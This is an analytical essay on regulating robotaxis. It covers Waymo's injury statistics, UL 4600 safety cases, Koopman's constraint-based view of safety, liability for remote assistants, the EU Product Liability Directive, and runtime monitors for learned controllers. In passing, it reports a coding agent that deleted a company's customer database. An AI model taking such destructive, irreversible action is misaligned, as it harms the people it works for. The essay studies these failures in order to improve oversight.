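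Differences between companies are the hardest to see, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that nobody outside a company can calculate its crash rate without its mileage. Teoh and colleagues judged that 35 percent of Cruise's reported crashes were, or might have been, serious enough to report to the police, compared with 18 percent of Waymo's. The difference doesn't show that Cruise crashed more often per mile, but it suggests that Waymo's record can't be used to judge another company's safety.

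An industry-wide average wouldn't solve the problem. If one company drives 95 percent of the miles with an injury rate 80 percent below the human one, and another drives the rest with an injury rate twice the human one, the combined rate is still 71 percent below the human one. Waymo's average has a similar weakness because it combines every software version since the service began. A bad update could double the crash rate for a month and barely change the average.

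### Does a large fall in injuries outweigh its distribution?

One reply to these worries is that 841 fewer injury crashes matter more than how the remaining ones are distributed. Waymo cites a RAND model in which deploying cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much better ones. The people hurt in crashes that earlier deployment would have prevented are harder to identify than someone a robotaxi has hit.

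Koopman argues that acceptable safety requires more than a good overall record. He would also require that a car not drive negligently, not shift risk onto vulnerable people, and not show a pattern of behaviour that would justify a recall. He suspects that the public judges each crash by whether a human driver would have avoided it, so a company with good statistics could still lose its credibility after a few crashes that any attentive person would have prevented.

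The reply is a convincing argument for keeping Waymo's cars on the road. If nearly everyone's risk falls, stopping the service because some people gain less than others would leave more people injured, including many of the pedestrians and cyclists whom critics want to protect. The reply is a much weaker argument for tolerating a particular fault, because a company can correct how its cars treat school buses, or keep them out of a street that fire engines need, without giving up the reduction in injuries elsewhere. Koopman's requirements therefore work best as limits that a company must meet in addition to having a good average safety record. They would do harm if regulators banned the whole service for any breach.

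How much robotaxis improve safety also depends on which trips they replace. Waymo argues that total traffic would have to grow by more than 80 percent before its service increased crashes. But if its cars have 18 percent of the human injury-crash rate, they could drive about five and a half miles for every human-driven mile they replace before injury crashes increased. If a passenger would otherwise have taken the train, the trip replaces no driving, and even a very safe car adds some risk. The crash rate per mile doesn't measure which kind of trip is more common.

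### Which safeguards deserve the credit?

Waymo's record reflects the combined effect of all the factors in its cars' safety. The cars use detailed maps and drive only where the company allows them to. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts see the restriction to pre-mapped urban roads as a limitation of the data. Remote staff answer queries that the cars' software sends, and Waymo says this has helped it expand safely. The vehicles are also modern, and the software can't be impaired by alcohol or distracted by a phone.

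Some of the benefit comes from having fewer people in the car. In 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, the car was empty. About 81 percent of those crashes damaged only property, compared with 55 percent when someone was inside. This is a real safety gain, and the hierarchy of protective measures puts this kind first because it removes the risk to occupants entirely. But it can't be the main explanation, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off an airbag in any of the vehicles involved were also 82 percent rarer than for human drivers.

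The record can't show whether any single safeguard transfers, because it compares human drivers who have one set of safeguards with an AI driver that has another. If constant attention prevented 900 of 1,000 injury crashes, but the AI driver's poor response to police hand signals caused 80 new ones, the total would be 180, a reduction of 82 percent. The result would be the same if every old safeguard transferred perfectly and constant attention prevented only 820 crashes.

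The record shows that, on the streets where Waymo operates, a combination of safeguards without a human driver can protect people from injury better than the usual combination with one. The gains have more than made up for any protection lost by removing the driver. Waymo could make the record more informative by first changing a single safeguard in randomly chosen cars, such as the rules for when a car must request help from a remote assistant, and publishing the crash rates of cars with and without the change.

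## Should standards be adapted, supplemented or rebuilt?

Waymo built its safety record in cars that still have steering wheels, without having to pass any federal test of driving competence. Regulators and manufacturers can cite that record as a reason to change little. Critics point to the incidents involving school buses and closed lanes and say the standards are incomplete, though they disagree about how much is missing. Some would add a documented safety argument to the existing rules, while Koopman would go further and change how engineers define "safe".

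### Keep the standards, remove the driver

In 2025 the US Transportation Department set a goal of "removing unnecessary regulatory barriers" to automated vehicles, according to Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills*. NHTSA's proposals on gear displays and brake pedals put that goal into practice.

There is a good case for stopping there. Rules on seat belts and stopping distances draw on decades of crash experience, and they carry over to driverless cars. New rules take years to write, and nobody yet knows which competence tests predict crashes, so acting too early could fix the wrong test in law. Meanwhile, NHTSA can act on defects and enforce the standards it has not yet amended. In September 2026 it was investigating whether Tesla's Cybercab taxis in Austin complied with those standards (Bode, 2026, *Musk’s Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards*).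 Industry also wants the same rules everywhere. In its *Letter for the Record on SELF DRIVE Act* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks Congress to prevent a patchwork of state regulations.

The weakness is that Waymo's record covers only its own cars. Another company's cars could meet every amended standard and still drive into a closed lane on their first day of service.

### Add a safety case

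To make a safety case, that company would have to explain, with evidence, why its cars can cope with closed lanes. UL 4600, a standard from the American organisation UL, sets out what a safety case must cover for products that operate without human supervision. Koopman originated it, according to Digital Futures' *Re-imagining Safety Engineering for Embodied AI Systems* (2025), and the first edition appeared in 2020.

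A developer who follows UL 4600 starts with a broad claim, such as "this robotaxi is acceptably safe in Austin", and divides it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one. The standard lists many topics to consider, called prompts, including data quality, maintenance and pedestrian behaviour. The third edition, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient", and developers are expected to add topics of their own.

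One highly recommended prompt is to add up the risks from all hazards. ISO 26262 doesn't explicitly require this, as Koopman and Widen point out, and engineers who use the standard usually reduce the risk of each hazard separately. If a car has 1,000 hazards and each causes one death per 10 billion miles, each risk looks negligible, but together they cause one death per 10 million miles, about nine times the US traffic death rate.

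A company might claim that its cars detect a school bus, stay stopped until the stop arm retracts, and get a correct answer whenever they request help from a remote assistant. Track tests could support the claim about detection, and simulations could support the claim about staying stopped, but the claim about assistants would need tests of the assistants. A reviewer who found no such tests could have objected before the Austin incident in January 2026, when an assistant gave the wrong answer.

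UL 4600 also requires developers to check their claims on the road, using measures called safety performance indicators. Suppose a company claims that its cars illegally pass a school bus at most once in 10,000 encounters, but they do so three times in the first 5,000. If the claim were true, the chance of three or more violations would be about 1.4 percent. The company has good reason to drop the claim and restrict its cars, even if nobody has been hurt.

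According to UL, however, the standard sets neither an acceptable level of risk nor pass/fail criteria, which allows it to cover mining machines and small drones as well as cars. Koopman and Widen add that whoever writes the safety case decides what "safe" means in it. A company could therefore write an excellent argument for an undemanding goal. It could also base the argument on a bad assumption, such as Boeing's assumption about how pilots would respond to a fault.

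American lawmakers have taken up the idea. The SELF DRIVE Act would require manufacturers to develop a safety case for each automated driving system and make it available to regulators (Sidley, *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*). A House panel advanced the bill 12 to 11 in February 2026 (Briceno, 2026, *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*). A House proposal on automated trucks also includes a safety case (Holland & Knight, 2026). The Chamber of Commerce supports the SELF DRIVE Act, so, at least in this form, much of the industry accepts adding to the old standards.

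The form matters because, according to Smart Cities Dive, the January draft would let manufacturers certify their own safety cases. Self-certification works reasonably well for brakes, since anyone with a test track can repeat the stopping test. But a safety case is an argument, which can't be checked by repeating a measurement, so an independent expert has to read it and look for what is missing. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, similarly argues in The Irish Times' *Why driverless vehicles just can’t quit humans* (2025) that companies should have to explain what they are doing and why they think it is safe, and that regulators should question them.

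The bill would also override state restrictions. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told Congress that it had "grave concerns" about this assertion of federal authority (Brooks, 2026). Depending on the final wording, states might lose measures such as California's ban on Waymo's driverless cars on freeways. In that case, the bill would introduce a document that manufacturers certify themselves while removing a power that has taken cars off dangerous roads.

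### Change what "safe" means

Koopman, in *Embodied AI Safety*, the title of his 2025 book and of a talk about it, argues that engineers should stop treating safety as the reduction of total risk. That total is roughly

*R* = Σ *p*ᵢ*s*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of a particular harm and *s*ᵢ is its severity. The calculation leaves out some of the human driver's old duties, such as obeying traffic law and making way for a fire engine.

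Koopman would write these duties into the design as constraints. A design *x* is acceptable only if

*R*(*x*) ≤ *R*(max), and *x* meets constraint *j*, for every *j*

Low total risk remains one requirement. The others are his bans on negligent driving, unfair shifts of risk and behaviour that could prompt a recall, and legal restrictions, such as limits on where passengers may get out. A better score on one requirement can't compensate for failing another.

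This may be more practical as well as fairer. To include a blocked fire engine in the sum, engineers would need to assign it a severity, which depends on something the car can't detect, such as whether someone is trapped in a burning building several streets away. Koopman and Widen instead suggest a rule that the car must leave the traffic lane when a fire engine with its lights and siren on is nearby, whatever collision risk the software calculates. Another of their rules would keep robotaxis off a road where one has already got stuck.

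Koopman also thinks the car industry's definition of safety, the absence of unreasonable risk, is too weak. In a June 2025 talk, he argued that in practice the phrase means a car isn't dangerous enough to recall. He compared such a car to something that is non-toxic but not necessarily edible.

Meeting every constraint can mean accepting more injuries. Suppose one version of the software would injure 10 people a year but break a constraint, while another would injure 12 but meet every constraint. Koopman's approach selects the version that injures 12. This is easy to defend if the constraint protects people who never agreed to the risk, but much harder if it only preserves a driving habit. Strict constraints can also conflict, leaving no acceptable design at all. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) warns that regulations that treat safety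 as absolute can leave developers unsure of their legal position or, at worst, keep the technology off the road. A usable constraint therefore needs a threshold. For example, "no unfair shift of risk" might become "no group of road users has a higher injury rate than before", with a stated amount of evidence required to show this.

Koopman and Widen propose broader definitions but would keep existing methods for finding and analysing hazards. They allow that ISO 26262 might keep narrower definitions for its own purposes, but they want UL 4600 to adopt the broader ones. This would fix UL 4600's main weakness, which is that whoever writes a safety case can choose an undemanding meaning of "safe".

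### Koopman's trolley

The duty to answer for a mistake is especially hard to reassign. Koopman's *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI* examines this duty using an imaginary trolley that follows a guide wire along a public road, so the only driving left is stopping and going at traffic lights. The trolley runs a red light and hits someone. Koopman then changes the trolley a little at a time.

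| Step | What changes |
|---|---|
| 1a | A person on board works an accelerator and a brake |
| 1b | Ride-hail drivers use their own cars, and an adapter box follows the wire |
| 2 | The operator moves to a remote centre with a video feed and realistic controls |
| 3 | "Stop" and "go" buttons on a touch screen replace the pedals |
| 4 | The computer stops and goes by itself, while the operator watches and corrects it |
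| 5 | When the computer is unsure of the light, it stops and asks whether it is green or red |
| 6a | Operators work in a call centre and connect only when the computer asks |
| 6b | It turns out that a trained model processes the operator's answer, though "go" still makes the vehicle go |
| 7 | The company renames the operator a "remote assistant" |

Up to step 6b, Koopman holds the operator responsible for wrongly pressing "go", provided the equipment worked and a reasonable operator would have seen the red light. At step 7 the engineering stays the same, but the company now says the computer does all the driving, so no person can have driven negligently and any mistake must be a design defect. Koopman concludes that anyone whose advice is very likely to change the vehicle's behaviour in a way that affects safety is a remote driver. That person should owe other road users a duty of care,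 the legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm them.

Something close to the trolley crash has already happened. In January 2024, a remote operator's wrong command sent a Waymo car through a red light, and a moped rider fell, presumably while reacting to the car. No injuries were reported, according to Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*. Waymo told a Senate committee that its remote staff "provide guidance" and that the vehicle is always in charge of the driving, according to Koopman's *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*.

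The argument has a gap, because small steps can add up to a real difference even if no single step makes it, just as no particular minute separates day from night. The trolley also moves practically every time someone presses "go", whereas a real car may still check for cross traffic and refuse a bad instruction, in which case the computer shares the decision. Company records could show how often cars refuse. "Assistant" is a fair description if a car rejects most wrong answers, but if it obeys 99 of 100, the assistant is effectively driving.

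The newsletter Changing Lanes says it is a mistake to attack remote assistance itself, but objects to the industry's reluctance to discuss the practice and to operators who work across borders. Koopman agrees that asking for help is a sensible feature, and the dispute is about who is liable when that help is wrong.

If the computer accepts bad advice while it is driving, he would prefer to treat that as the computer's mistake and hold the manufacturer responsible, as an employer would be for a negligent driver. If the computer can't cope, it must hand over completely to a qualified human driver. He advises against blaming the assistants, who could become scapegoats for a badly designed system, but he would still require them to hold driving licences, work within the local courts' jurisdiction and leave a record of every decision.

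Others focus on the companies that employ remote staff. The Law Commission (2023), which advises on law reform in England and Wales, considered a licence for organisations that drive vehicles remotely, with a safety case and a duty of candour. Matthew Wansley, an American law professor, proposes simulated emergencies, audits that actively look for failures, and a way to keep vehicles out of an area during a real emergency (Legal Theory Blog's *Wansley on Backroom Drivers* (2026)). A simulated blackout might have revealed in advance the backlog of requests that Waymo faced during the San Francisco power cut.

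Calling the staff "assistants" may shield them from negligence claims, but it also seems to bring their mistakes within the safety case. UL 4600 excludes the risks that people add or remove by driving or supervising a vehicle but includes support services that the vehicle's safety depends on.

### What product liability law adds

Someone hurt by a robotaxi that no person was driving generally has to sue over the product and show that the car was defective. American courts often judge a design by whether a reasonable alternative would have avoided the harm, so the victim may need experts to examine a neural network that its own developers can't fully explain. In a negligence case against a driver accused of running a red light, the victim has to show that the driver failed to take reasonable care, and a video of the junction may be enough. Koopman says product cases are much more expensive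 and harder to win (*Remote Operators and Their Accountability*).

New European rules make product liability claims easier. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. It counts software as a product, and its recitals say that the law should treat developers of AI systems as manufacturers, as DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* notes. A company that builds robotaxis for its own fleet is also a manufacturer.

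Under the directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Suppose a robotaxi that entered service in 2027 runs a red light in Lyon and breaks a cyclist's leg. The cyclist still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but the court must presume a defect if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage, or if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has required. The court must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the cyclist shows that a defect is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

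The directive also addresses products that change after sale. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning. A manufacturer can't escape liability by showing that a later update introduced the fault if it controlled that update. It may also be liable for failing to supply an update needed for safety.

For remote assistants, the directive closes part of the gap that Koopman describes. A manufacturer's liability isn't reduced when a third party's mistake contributed to the harm, but the product itself must still be defective. If the assistant saw a clear picture of a red light from the car and pressed "go" anyway, the company could argue that the assistant's mistake was the only failure. The cyclist could then sue for negligence under national law, which the directive leaves in place. A court might also count remote assistance as part of the product, since the directive covers digital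 services that a product needs to perform one of its functions.

The directive compensates only individuals, and covers lost data only if they didn't use it professionally, so it would not help a company like PocketOS, whose coding agent deleted its customer database. Manufacturers also keep a defence if scientific and technical knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under the manufacturer's control. When a learned controller fails in a situation that nobody thought to test, lawyers will probably argue over whether the defect was impossible to discover or merely overlooked.

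The EU planned a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew the proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps this left and the case for a new attempt. In October 2026, Parliament's centrist groups disagreed about trying again, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Is "safer than a human on average" enough?

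Koopman and Widen report that Waymo and Cruise both used a better overall record than human drivers as the main criterion in their public case for safety. Tsipursky (2026) replies in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* that a car may do well on an average road in normal conditions without showing how it will behave in unruly ones.

NHTSA is closer to the critics on this point than its discussion of barriers suggests. Historically, it has acted on specific faults even when the average safety record was good. For example, it investigated 956 Tesla crashes in which 29 people died. The resulting recall addressed a pattern of drivers not paying enough attention and the system working on roads it wasn't designed for, and nobody had to show that the cars were worse than average.

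People who rely on averages should change their minds if a fleet with a good record is found to have raised the risk for one group, or if a known fault still injures people after several repairs. Koopman should give up a constraint if a fair comparison of two software versions shows that it leads to more deaths and protects nobody. Crash data can't settle the whole dispute, because whether a machine may break the law to prevent injuries is partly a moral question, and people who agree on the data can still disagree about it.

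### Can a simpler controller keep a learned one safe?

The old standards would need few changes if a runtime monitor could block every dangerous command, but it is doubtful that one could on open roads. Koopman and Widen give the example of yellow tape around an emergency scene, which a car might classify as flimsy plastic that it can safely drive through. A monitor that stopped the car for every object would stop it at the tape, but it would also raise many false alarms.

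Companies could test whether the old standards are enough by replaying recorded serious incidents and near misses with a conventional monitor switched on, then counting how many it prevents and how often it stops the car unnecessarily. Preventing 95 of 100 with few needless stops would strongly support keeping the old standards. If the monitor prevented only 40, because the rest involved signs, police officers and school buses, someone would have to assess the AI driver itself. Monitors suit factories better than roads, so a single decision for all AI-operated products would be a mistake.

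### Can a competence standard wait?

NHTSA is amending the old rules before it has a driving test. The SELF DRIVE Act would require federal safety standards by September 2027, according to Legis1, but a deadline doesn't guarantee that a valid test will be ready. A safety case requirement could start sooner because it needs no agreed pass mark. Koopman's duty of care could also start sooner. Under it, a court would compare the computer with a careful human driver after a crash. But this helps victims only after they are harmed, and it is less of a deterrent to a company that expects to go bankrupt or win in court.

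Waiting is easier to defend if faults first appear in harmless incidents and regulators get them fixed before anyone is hurt. Waymo's first school bus recall supports waiting because it came before any collision, but the later incidents count against it. Companies with less experience will be a harder test. If their cars injure people at a higher rate than human drivers do in the first few million miles, the agency will have waited too long.

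Regulators could also test whether safety cases should fill the gap. Before each major release, independent reviewers could read the company's safety case and list the faults they expect. A year later, the regulator could compare that list with the recalls. Independent review should be compulsory if the reviewers foresaw most of the faults, but if they foresaw hardly any, the money would be better spent on developing the driving test.
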